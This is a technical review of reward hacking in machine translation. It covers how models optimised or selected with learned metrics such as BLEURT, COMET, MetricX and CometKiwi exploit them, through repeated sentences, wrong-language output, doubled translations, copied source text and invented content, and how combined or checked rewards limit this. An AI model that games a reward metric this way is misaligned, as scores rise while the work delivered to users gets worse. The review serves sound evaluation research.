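### Why mainly out of English

The damage from optimising BLEURT depended heavily on the translation direction. The table gives relative changes at the point where BLEURT was highest. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Training steps |
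|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% | 1,400 |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% | 100 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% | 250 |

BLEURT peaked early for the models translating into English, so they had moved much less from their starting point. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) had earlier found BLEURT fairly harmless in this direction. The study used BLEURT to train four models that translate into English, with a method that contrasts the best and worst of ten candidates. BLEURT scores rose by 11% to 80%, while BLEU fell in three of the four cases, including an eight-point drop for Japanese. But crowd workers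 who compared about 150 pairs of translations saw no collapse in quality. They judged that the BLEURT-trained version covered more of the content in 23% of cases and less in 17%, and they found no difference in fluency.

Yan and colleagues report the difference between translation directions without explaining it. It most likely arises because BLEURT has seen many more ratings of English text. Its developers tuned the original version only on translations into English, and *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (2020) describes its extension to other languages. Pu and colleagues describe their own ratings, which cover 12 languages, as "heavily skewed towards English". With fewer ratings, the scores of German or Chinese outputs are less constrained. But nobody seems to have tested this explanation by training BLEURT on equal amounts of each language. The amount of data also can't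 be the whole explanation, because Finnish had fewer ratings than English too, and its collapse was only partial.

Ordinary validation against human ratings would not have revealed the danger. The largest model in Pu and colleagues' study uses the same base network as BLEURT-20. Its segment-level agreement with human ratings, measured by a variant of Kendall's tau, was 0.459 from English to German and 0.462 from German to English. Agreement was also 0.459 from English to Chinese, but only 0.145 from Chinese to English. English to Chinese, which later collapsed, therefore looked safer than Chinese to English.

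BLEURT's scores for English text can also mislead training. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) trained a model to translate English into Central Aymara and back, rewarding it for similarity between the original English and the reconstruction. With BLEURT as the similarity measure, the model quickly learned to score highly while its Aymara translations collapsed. With chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, the translations improved. The BLEURT test covered only one language and one model size.

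### Why COMET and UniTE held up better

When Yan and colleagues optimised COMET, UniTE scores rose in all six translation directions and BLEU fell by between 3% and 15%. Optimising UniTE lowered BLEU further, by up to 39% from English to German. They suggest that these models chose different words from the reference with similar meanings. Shu and colleagues' human ratings make that plausible, but Yan and colleagues collected none.

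Yan and colleagues also did not isolate what makes COMET and UniTE more robust. Access to the source sentence is not essential, because UniTE also avoided collapse without it. Both metrics use the multilingual network XLM-RoBERTa, whereas BLEURT-20 uses another, RemBERT. The choice of network may matter, but COMET and UniTE are poor checks on each other because they share one and may miss the same flaws. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a flaw that all the metrics share.

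*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that COMET gives positive scores to empty translations. In most language pairs tested, about 0.25% of empty lines scored higher than a real system's translation of the same sentence. COMET is also rather insensitive to wrong numbers.

### Two repairs

Yan and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the English-to-German collapse. One was to keep some ordinary maximum-likelihood training, with a weight λ that sets the balance:

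Loss = λ · (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) · (maximum-likelihood loss)

The maximum-likelihood part heavily penalises a model that writes the hotel text for every source. The best results came with λ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore stayed about level and the learned metrics rose. Stopping the original training before the collapse gave larger gains in BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but BLEU and BERTScore declined.

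The other fix was to optimise two metrics together. A text that exploits BLEURT gains little if the other metric scores it very low. Optimising BLEURT with BERTScore preserved the word-based scores and raised COMET and UniTE. Optimising BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5% without lowering BLEU, whereas optimising COMET alone raised them less and lowered BLEU.

The researchers also measured the entropy of the outputs, which is low when a model repeats the same sentences. Under BLEURT alone it was 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination it was 11.55 bits, the same as for the human references and the maximum possible for 3,003 sentences. Both combinations clearly stopped the repetition, but the evidence that they improved translation is weaker because it comes from one language direction and from metrics that were partly in the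 reward or closely related to it.

### Use as rewards today

Developers still train translation models on several of these metrics, increasingly in combination. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that BLEU fell rapidly when COMET or its reference-free relative CometKiwi was the only quality reward, as the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied source words. When the reward combined BLEU with COMET, both scores rose together in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) also combines a learned reward model with BLEU. Some developers use word-overlap metrics as rewards without a learned metric. *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize* (2026) compares BLEU with chrF++ for speech translation and chooses chrF++.

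BLEURT now seems to be used more often as an evaluator than as a reward, but its scores should still be interpreted with care. In *GRRM* (2026), a translation system with some of the highest BLEURT scores did much worse when a reasoning model judged its output.

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader mixture that combines chrF with a learned quality estimation metric, a model that marks individual errors, a judge of naturalness and a general reward model. In human evaluation, the largest model beat its starting model in seven of ten language pairs and was about equal in the two pairs that translate into German. It did worse from Japanese to English because it mistranslated more names.

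## Wrong numbers and names in translations chosen by COMET

Translation models did not collapse when Yan and colleagues trained them against COMET, but the metric has a weakness that can damage translations even without training. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) tested COMET by using it to choose among many sampled translations of a sentence. The chosen translations contained more wrong numbers than those chosen by word overlap, and probably more misspelt names too.

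### Choosing the translation most like the others

MBR decoding compares each candidate with other possible translations of the same source, which stand in for references that nobody has written. Given a source x, a set of candidates C and a set S of these pseudo-references, it chooses

y\* = the h in C with the highest value of (1/|S|) · Σ u(x, h, s), summed over all s in S

where u is the metric, which may ignore x, and |S| is the number of pseudo-references. Usually the same samples serve as both C and S, so 100 samples require about 10,000 comparisons. The method assumes that the samples roughly cover what human translators might write, in which case a candidate close to most of them is probably good.

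Take a German sentence saying that Green left the band in 1970, three years after its founding, and three sampled translations:

- A: "Green quit the group in 1970, when it was three years old."
- B: "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980."
- C: "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970."

B and C are real outputs from Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment. A and the scores below are invented, and the averages leave out each candidate's comparison with itself.

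| Candidate | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.78 | – | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | – | 0.75 |

B wins although its year is wrong, because its wording is closest to that of the other two. If the metric deducted 0.10 whenever the years disagreed, B would lose 0.10 in both comparisons and drop to 0.69. C would lose 0.10 only in the comparison with B, drop to 0.70 and win. With a deduction of less than 0.08, B would still win.

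With many samples, the protection depends on how common the error is. Suppose a share q of the samples contains the same wrong year, the rest contain the correct one, and each mismatch lowers a candidate's score by p. A wrong candidate then loses p(1 − q) on average and a correct one loses pq, so the wrong year has a net disadvantage of p(1 − 2q). This disadvantage shrinks as the error becomes more common and turns into an advantage once more than half the samples share it.

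### What the metrics let through

Amrhein and Sennrich drew 100 sample translations per sentence from two small models, one for German to English and one for English to German. They used about 1,000 test sentences per direction from the 2021 WMT news data, each with two human translations. They compared BLEU and chrF++ with two versions of COMET. The 2020 version predicts overall quality ratings, and the 2021 version predicts scores based on the errors that annotators mark.

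A script then compared the numbers in each chosen translation with those in the source. It calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the translation's numbers that match the source with the share of the source's numbers that reappear in the translation. For personal names, the script compared the chosen translation with a human translation instead of the source.

| Translation (F1, %) | Numbers, into English | Numbers, into German | Names, into English | Names, into German |
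|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

Even the human translations score below 100%, because the script counts "fifteen" for "15" or "15:00" for "3 pm" as an error. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked all the flagged numbers in the MBR outputs by hand. About 3% of numbers were false alarms, whichever metric was used to choose the translations. Real errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version.

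The evidence on names is weaker, because the hand check covered only numbers and the 2020 COMET did about as well as BLEU on names in English. Some individual errors are clear, though, such as a headline in which the Algerian president's name, Tebboune, became "Tebboene".

Beam search made fewer of these errors than any of the MBR methods, because random samples contain mistakes that the most probable translations don't. Some of the errors therefore come from sampling. But all four metrics chose from samples of the same models, so the differences between them are due to the metrics and how they respond to flawed pseudo-references.

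Those flawed pseudo-references explain much of the 2021 version's poor result. When Amrhein and Sennrich instead used it to pick the sample closest to the two human translations, its F1 score for numbers rose to 91.4% into English and 86.0% into German. chrF++ still scored higher than both COMET versions into German, at 93.6%.

### The price of a wrong digit

The researchers next measured how much such errors lower COMET scores. They made one change to a human translation and scored the result against the same 100 samples as before. They either added, deleted or replaced a digit in a number or a letter in a name or ordinary noun, or replaced the whole number, name or noun. They repeated the test with beam search outputs, scored against the two human translations. The table shows the average effect on the 2020 COMET score.

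| Changed item | Scored against samples | Scored against human translations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | −0.037 | −0.068 |
| Name | −0.068 | −0.123 |
| Ordinary noun | −0.232 | −0.360 |

Replacing a whole noun with another noun lowered the COMET score far more than replacing a whole number did, by 0.347 compared with 0.040 for translation into German. Fluency alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why COMET penalises a misspelt noun, which is visibly broken, more than a wrong digit, which leaves the sentence fluent.

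Every kind of change to a number lowered the average COMET score, but by too little to matter much. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, three times the deduction for an error in a number. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore easily outscore a correct one if its wording is slightly better.

This also resolves an apparent contradiction with the 2021 WMT metrics contest, where COMET mostly preferred a correct human translation to a copy with swapped numbers. The two texts in that test were otherwise identical, so even a tiny deduction for the swapped numbers ranked the correct one higher. Sampled translations differ in many ways at once, so other differences can outweigh a small deduction.

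### Retraining on planted errors

If the problem was too few wrong numbers in COMET's training data, adding more should help. Amrhein and Sennrich planted errors in about 61,000 rated translations, lowered each rating by a fixed penalty and added these translations to the roughly 640,000 original training examples. They tried penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations.

Retraining with the largest penalty raised the average deduction for a changed number from 0.037 to 0.393, above the 0.337 for a changed noun. But replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun. The retrained metric agreed with human rankings of translation systems as well as before.

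Yet the chosen translations improved only modestly. The F1 score for numbers rose from 90.3% to 92.7% into English and from 89.1% to 90.2% into German, where translations chosen by BLEU and chrF++ still scored higher. The score for names in German rose more, from 54.2% to 60.5%, but also remained below theirs.

Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-RoBERTa, the pre-trained network inside COMET, represents different numbers and rare names too similarly for later training to separate them, but they did not test this directly. Planting more errors did not help, and the benefit gradually shrank once they made up more than a tenth of the data. The formula for the net disadvantage also implies that a stricter metric can't remove an error that most of the samples share.

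### Why people may prefer these translations anyway

Meanwhile, human evaluations had favoured MBR decoding with a neural metric. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 samples per sentence and used BLEURT to choose among them. Professional translators then marked the errors in the results. A major error counted 5 points, and most minor errors counted 1.

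From English to German, the average penalty per sentence was 2.03 points with beam search, 1.86 with selection by BLEU, and 1.57 and 1.66 with selection by two versions of BLEURT. The second version of BLEURT also reduced major terminology errors from 151 to 98 and major mistranslations from 70 to 58. From German to English, BLEURT also had the lowest penalties, but beam search was already at 0.35 and the differences were small.

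These results are compatible with more wrong numbers, because rare errors have little effect on an average. Suppose one sentence in five contains a number and the share of wrong numbers rises by 12 percentage points, roughly the difference between BLEU and the 2021 COMET. Then 2.4% of sentences gain a major error, which adds 0.12 points to the average penalty, much less than the 0.46-point improvement with the better BLEURT version. A reader who needs the right date or dose may still prefer the beam search output.

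The two studies also used different metrics for MBR. Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT and Amrhein and Sennrich used COMET, so neither study shows how the other's metric would have performed.

The quality of the generator also matters. With Freitag and colleagues' main model, which had 375 million parameters, BLEURT selection raised the translators' rating from 4.47 to 4.67 on a scale from 0 to 6. When they repeated the experiment with a 93-million-parameter model, selection raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered the translators' rating from 4.31 to 3.55, so selection alone was enough to produce reward gaming. Amrhein and Sennrich's models had the same basic dimensions as this smaller model.

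Choosing the sample with the best quality estimation score was even riskier. When Freitag and colleagues did this with two reference-free versions of COMET on the larger model's samples, the ratings fell to 4.05 and 3.44, and some of the chosen translations had nothing to do with the source. MBR offers some protection against this because a translation unrelated to the source also differs from most other samples.

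### Choosing with several metrics

Selecting translations with one metric is still unsafe when the generator is stronger. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations per segment from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They compared the selected translations with the output of greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Raters marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

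Choosing translations with a single neural metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. The raters found it significantly worse in four cases, including Chinese to English with MetricX and English to Malayalam with IndicCOMET, a version of COMET for Indian languages. The same translations had scored significantly better on other neural metrics, so evaluating with a related metric did not remove the bias, a problem known as metric interference.

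In one example, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET, a larger relative of COMET, selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave this translation 10 penalty points for accuracy and the greedy translation none. COMET-22 and a recent version of CometKiwi scored the wrong translation lower than the greedy one.

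Kovacs and colleagues therefore combined metrics. Each metric ranks the 128 candidates, and the method chooses the candidate with the best average rank. Ranks can be averaged even though the metrics have different scales. Combining metrics guards against gaming in the same way as Yan and colleagues' training on two metrics at once. The most successful combination contained both neural and word-overlap metrics. Raters judged it significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it had the lowest penalty in every language pair except English to Hindi.

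BLEURT had helped three years earlier, but single metrics no longer did. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the earlier gains came mostly from fluency and style, and that modern models are already fluent, so the loss of accuracy outweighs what is left to gain. In Chinese user reviews, for instance, selection with MetricX lowered the fluency penalty from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but raised the accuracy penalty from 1.23 to 2.36. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Freitag and colleagues had also found fewer mistranslations and omissions with BLEURT.

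Only one rater judged each segment, and the study did not count wrong numbers or names separately. It shows that combining metrics can improve translations overall, but not that doing so fixes this weakness. If every metric in the combination penalizes a wrong digit too lightly, their average rank will too.

### Newer metrics

How well the newest metrics detect wrong numbers is somewhat uncertain, because most recent tests focus on other errors. The 2025 WMT contest included four challenge sets (collections of examples designed to expose a metric's flaws), but none was specifically about numbers or names.

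CoDrift came closest, with 3,326 examples built around translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi and MetricX often scored these translations highly. In the same contest, systems had to mark the exact words that were wrong. The best system averaged an F1 score of 13.5%, compared with 47.5% for a second human annotator. For 2026, WMT again invited researchers to build test sets on which metrics fail.

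Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested errors closer to wrong names in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*. They built 1,031 pairs of translations that differ by a single error, such as "king" for "duke" or "pigeon" for "crow". All the metrics they tested, including COMET-22, XCOMET, MetricX-24 and a GPT-based judge, scored a reasonable translation above an unrelated one. But each missed some of the small errors. MetricX-24 did best overall. The team also measured how far the scores fell, which matters more for selection than whether they fell at all. Classical Chinese is an especially hard test because the learned metrics were trained mostly on translations between modern languages.

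A 2025 contest on translating names scored the names separately from COMET and combined the two scores, so that a high COMET score could not make up for wrong names. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) reports similar COMET scores for three approaches, although Gemini translated the names better.

Small translation models, at least, still produce many wrong numbers that a metric could miss. In *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, Kaye (2026) tested five models with up to about 8 billion parameters on translation between English and German, giving one point for the right value and one for the right format. When the prompt simply asked for a translation, the best model earned 92% of the points for numbers into German and 88% into English, while the weakest earned 22% into German.

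## Multilingual translation trained without reference translations

Training against BLEU, BLEURT or the standard version of COMET requires a human translation of every source sentence. Few such translations exist for a pair such as Azerbaijani and Portuguese, though text in either language alone is much easier to find. Quality estimation (QE) needs no reference translation, so it is the obvious reward for such low-resource pairs.

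In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that training a translation model with a QE reward on about 10,000 untranslated sentences worked much better than training it on up to three million sentence pairs mined from Wikipedia. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model that they had already trained on 200,000 sentence pairs in English, Ukrainian and Czech. The mined pairs did not improve this model consistently, probably because many of them were bad translations.

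But QE metrics are trained on human ratings, which are scarce for the same languages. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used chrF++ as the only automatic score for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody had shown that learned metrics are reliable for those languages.

### Rising reward, falling quality

He et al. use a training method that resembles best-of-n. The model samples eight translations of each source sentence and trains on the one with the best QE score. They ran 10 or 20 rounds with three QE metrics, and in most settings BLEURT at some point fell while the reward kept rising.

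In one Chinese-to-English example, the correct translation is a heading, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", which scored 2.84 on a reference-free version of COMET. The same heading followed by five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60. A translation into German instead of English scored 4.58.

Such outputs were rare early in training and then surged. Repeated selection alone can produce this pattern. Suppose 0.1% of outputs have a defect that guarantees they are selected over outputs without it. Each round selects one of eight candidates per sentence, and the model then produces the defect as often as it appeared in the selected outputs. The defect's share would reach 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. Real training moves more slowly, but a developer who checks samples early may still see nothing wrong.

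The worst collapse was in the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. Its average BLEURT score on the Ukrainian and Czech pairs fell from 59.4 to 41.4, and its chrF score for Ukrainian to English fell from 45.3 to 10.2. Many outputs were in the wrong language. Standard COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6 even though it had access to the references. It is closely related to the reward and apparently misses the same errors, so this is another case of metric interference.

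He and colleagues then excluded from selection any candidate that was in the wrong language or whose length relative to the source fell outside the range covering the most common half of the training translations. The length rule would also reject about half of all human translations, but that matters little when only one candidate in eight has to pass. With both rules, NLLB-200's average BLEURT rose to 65.9.

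The LLaMA-2 model gained 11 BLEURT points on the same language pairs without the rules, so they were not always necessary. With UniTE as the reward, NLLB-200 got slightly worse on German and Chinese even with the rules, perhaps because they don't cover errors such as invented content of normal length. Professional translators compared the LLaMA-2 model's translations before and after training with the rules, and judged the new translation at least as good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. Nobody collected human judgements for Ukrainian or Czech.

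### Four exploits in newer metrics

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found similar problems in MetricX-24 and xCOMET, two much stronger metrics. The Carnegie Mellon team used only untranslated news text to train general language models to translate between many languages.

MetricX-24 scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. The table shows its scores for three bad German translations of a French sentence. The French sentence means that workers often need their superiors' approval for decisions and must follow instructions without questioning them.

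| Output | MetricX-24 score |
|---|---|
| An Italian translation | −0.35 |
| A paraphrase in French | −0.37 |
| A German translation with added claims about altering or refusing instructions | −0.29 |

The errors in these examples barely lower the score, since a perfect translation could score at most 0.37 points more. Liu and colleagues don't give the score of a correct translation, so the examples don't prove that translations with these errors score higher than correct ones.

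In the fourth exploit, a small model with half a billion parameters learned to write its translation, add a label meaning "Chinese translation", and then write the translation again. It did this in every output. MetricX and xCOMET can work with or without a reference, and either way they receive the texts joined together. Liu and colleagues think the metrics treat the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matches perfectly. They did not test this explanation on a metric without a reference mode. The larger models did not learn this exploit.

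The larger models mostly stopped using the target language. LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, produced 7.7% of its outputs in the wrong language before training and 92.4% after training on MetricX alone. The second figure includes text left in the source language. GRPO compares several outputs for the same sentence, and a model that writes poor Xhosa may well write fluent English. If MetricX ignores the language, the English output scores higher. Switching to English works for every input, like the final 7 in the Sudoku grids, whereas a better Xhosa translation needs different words each time.

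### A reward in three parts

Liu and colleagues' method, WALAR, combines MetricX with a language check and a measure of how well the words of the two texts match. For a source x and an output y, the reward is

r(x, y) = −25, if y is in the wrong language

r(x, y) = MetricX(x, y) + 20 · F1(x, y′), otherwise

where y′ is the output without any passages in another language.

The language check uses GlotLID, a classifier that recognises more than 1,600 languages. Because −25 is the worst MetricX score and F1 is never negative, an output in the wrong language can't score higher than one in the right language. This removes the incentive to switch languages or leave the source untranslated, as long as the classifier is right.

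It does nothing about additions and omissions, which are the job of the word-alignment score. An embedding network turns each word of both texts into a vector that depends on its context. The method pairs a source word with an output word if their similarity passes a threshold in both directions. With m source words, n output words and a pairs, precision is a/n and recall is a/m, which gives

F1 = 2a / (m + n)

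If a ten-word source and its ten-word translation have nine word pairs, F1 is 0.9, worth 18 points. Adding five invented words that match nothing in the source lowers F1 to 0.72, worth 14.4 points, so the total score rises only if the addition raises the MetricX score by more than 3.6. Leaving out four of the paired words instead lowers F1 to 0.625, a loss of 5.5 points.

The alignment score creates a new incentive to copy source words, since a word matches itself perfectly. A classifier that labels whole sentences may miss a few foreign words, as GlotLID often did in preliminary experiments. Liu and colleagues therefore used MaskLID, a tool that finds passages in a second language, and removed those passages before checking the language and counting pairs, so that copied words would not raise the alignment score. They report no results without this masking, so its effect is hard to judge.

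The printed formula seems to leave another loophole. It counts pairs, not distinct words, so if the model writes a translation twice, each source word can pair with both copies. Ten source words and twenty output words would yield twenty pairs and an F1 of 1.33, compared with 1 for a single perfect copy. That would reward repetition, which MetricX already favours. If the code follows the formula, the trained model does not seem to exploit this, because its outputs are on average only about 5% longer than the references.

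### What each part contributes

To separate the effects of the reward's three parts, Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3 with one, two or all three of them. They evaluated it on FLORES-101, a set of sentences that people have translated into 101 languages. The scores below are averages for translation out of seven languages. spBLEU is BLEU calculated on word pieces, which makes it usable across scripts. The xCOMET score is set to zero when the output is in the wrong language.

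| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| All three parts | 4.4% | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The references average 62.0 tokens. The language check prevents the collapse, but without the alignment score, spBLEU ends below its starting value. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to additions. Average length can't be the whole explanation, because the starting model wrote even longer outputs and had a higher spBLEU.

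The best alignment weight also depends on the metric. On validation data, raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, but xCOMET fell from 73.6 to 72.5 and MetricX also got worse. A weight of 25 was worse than 20 on all three. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trust spBLEU more for low-resource languages and suspect that training inflates scores on learned metrics. This is reasonable, but xCOMET and MetricX might also have worsened because the translations followed the source too literally. A weight of 5 gave the best xCOMET score and most of the spBLEU gain. No human raters compared the weights.

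### Results across 1,414 directions

With the full reward, all three models that Liu and colleagues trained improved on average. The table gives averages over all 1,414 translation directions.

| Model | spBLEU before | spBLEU after | xCOMET before | xCOMET after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX3, 8 billion parameters | 17.3 | 19.5 | 65.0 | 71.3 |
| TranslateGemma, 4 billion | 16.0 | 17.0 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
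| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.8 | 14.3 | 54.1 | 57.9 |

Gemini 3 Flash graded LLaMAX3's translations from 0 to 100 using the reference translations, and the average score rose from 57.3 to 67.0. In the grading instructions, 66 means a good translation with only minor issues. Part of the improvement came from using the right language more often, because outputs in the wrong language get the lowest score. The share of translations into Swahili that were actually in Swahili rose from 83% to nearly 100%.

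Liu and colleagues describe the trained LLaMAX3 as better than the strongest earlier language model of its size. That comparison leaves out older kinds of translation model. One of these, the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200, scored 24.3 on spBLEU in the same test, well above the trained LLaMAX3's 19.5, and about the same as LLaMAX3 on xCOMET.

A simpler use of the reward achieved much of the gain. The researchers sampled 32 translations per sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained LLaMAX3 on the selected translations by maximum likelihood. The resulting model scored 18.8 on spBLEU and 67.3 on xCOMET.

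Human judges compared LLaMAX3's translations before and after reinforcement learning:

| Direction | New version better | Equal | Old version better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

This is the best evidence that the improvement is real, because the judges had no part in the reward. But it covers only two translation directions and does not compare the full reward with simpler ones.

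The team still used reference translations outside training, to pick translation directions in which the starting model scored between 1 and 20 on spBLEU and to choose the weight of 20. Without the first step, spBLEU for translation out of the seven languages fell only slightly, from 18.1 to 17.8. The team also trained only on target languages that MetricX supports, and left out most of those written without spaces. Translation into languages outside the training set also improved, but languages that the metric has never seen remain a harder case.

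### Whether a quality estimator rewards copying

Kocmi and colleagues tested whether CometKiwi-XL, a larger version of CometKiwi that they used in ranking the WMT25 systems, gives high scores to copies of the source. Human references scored 0.55 on average, and exact copies of the source scored 0.23. The researchers also replaced the first part of each reference with the corresponding part of the source. The score fell to 0.46 when a quarter of the text was copied, 0.38 for half and 0.32 for three quarters. Copying that part scored hardly higher than leaving it blank.

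Liu and colleagues, by contrast, write that a QE model gives a repeated source sentence a perfect score. Both findings can be right, because they used different metrics (MetricX and xCOMET) and different texts. The WMT organisers scored exact copies of paragraphs, mostly around 100 words long, whereas Liu and colleagues' printed examples are single sentences that paraphrase the source or translate it into a third language.

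CometKiwi can apparently penalize a copy without detecting whether the output is in the target language. In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested metrics on two flawed Japanese-to-Chinese translations of each of 18 texts. One was entirely in English, and the other mixed English with Chinese. The 2022 version of CometKiwi scored the English version higher in 17 cases. MetricX-25 did so in 16, even though it had a Chinese reference. The sample is small, but the preference for English is very consistent.

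The low average of 0.23 for copying also doesn't show that training won't reward it. GRPO compares a copy with the model's other attempts, not with a human reference. If a weak model's attempts at a language score 0.20, GRPO reinforces a copy that scores 0.23. Copying may also score well on individual sentences despite the low average. The models in *Translation with Thought* did learn to copy source words. The remedy there was to add BLEU to the reward, but BLEU can't be computed without references.

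### Pairing CometKiwi with a similarity score

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used a simpler combination. Their reward is the plain average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, a network that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors whatever their language:

r(x, y) = ½ · (LaBSE similarity + CometKiwi score)

LaBSE should catch fluent translations that have lost the meaning of the source. On 5,060 translations from the untrained model, LaBSE and CometKiwi scores had a correlation of 0.53, so they measure partly different things. For Yoruba, LaBSE alone was better than CometKiwi at ranking translations by quality.

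Neither part of the reward checks the output's language, and LaBSE increases the reward for copying because an exact copy of the source has a similarity of 1. With the WMT organisers' CometKiwi score of 0.23, a copy would receive a reward of about 0.62. A translation with a CometKiwi score of 0.55 would receive a higher reward only if its LaBSE similarity were above 0.68.

Still, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues report gains in all 13 languages after training NLLB-200 with this reward on about 1,000 English sentences. The largest gain was 5.0 chrF++ points, for Traditional Chinese. In earlier work by He and colleagues, the same model had collapsed into the wrong language under a QE reward. The results may differ because Garcia-Estrada and colleagues froze the model and trained only a small set of added weights. In tests on two languages, the model did about as well without a KL penalty.

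People compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages and noticed the improvement only in Traditional Chinese, where they preferred the trained model in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. There was no significant difference for Turkish, Bengali or Polish. NLLB-200 is known to confuse Traditional with Simplified Chinese, so some of the gain may come from correcting that unusual defect.

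The researchers suspect reward hacking in Yoruba, where the larger model gained 0.12 chrF++ points and lost 0.006 on COMET, though changes this small could have other causes. The failure was much clearer in Tibetan, which improved in a short run but fell below 2 chrF++ in a run of 10,000 steps on news text. The researchers attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Once all the candidates for a sentence score nearly the same, this division turns negligible differences into large updates, and the model drifts into degenerate text. A better reward might delay this, but the immediate remedy is to stop training early, using a held-out set to decide when. Using chrF++ for that decision still requires a few reference translations.

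## Translation contests where automatic and human rankings disagree

The yearly general translation contest at WMT includes both systems tuned on metrics and systems that were not, so the two can be compared. Its organisers rank the entries with automatic metrics soon after the deadline and with human raters some months later. One system led the automatic ranking for almost every language pair in 2024, and a different system did so in 2025. Both did less well in the human ranking.

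In 2025, 36 teams entered the contest, and the organisers added 24 systems, mostly general-purpose language models. For most language pairs, annotators read each translation in segments of about 100 words, marked minor and major errors, then scored the segment from 0 to 100. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional translators marked errors using a more detailed scheme that converts each error into penalty points.

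### Unbabel-Tower70B in 2024

The 2024 contest had 11 language pairs, and Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all of them. In the human ranking it won eight, one fewer than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) conclude that the automatic scores were biased, probably because the automatic ranking used COMET, a metric that Unbabel's system also used to choose its outputs by MBR decoding.

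The organisers' ranking and Unbabel's system seem to have used related metrics rather than the same one. According to *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), the ranking combined MetricX-XL with CometKiwi-XL, whereas the system used the standard, reference-based COMET. If so, tuning on one metric gave the system an advantage on related metrics. The advantage was modest, though, since a system that wins eight of 11 language pairs is very good.

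### Shy-hunyuan-MT in 2025

A year later, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, led the automatic ranking in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human raters ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro best, placing it in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs they judged. The table compares the two systems in three pairs from the WMT25 findings of Kocmi and colleagues. AutoRank, the organisers' automatic ranking, gives the best system a 1, and higher values are worse. Human ranks are shown as ranges where significance tests could not separate neighbouring systems, and they count the human translation as a competitor.

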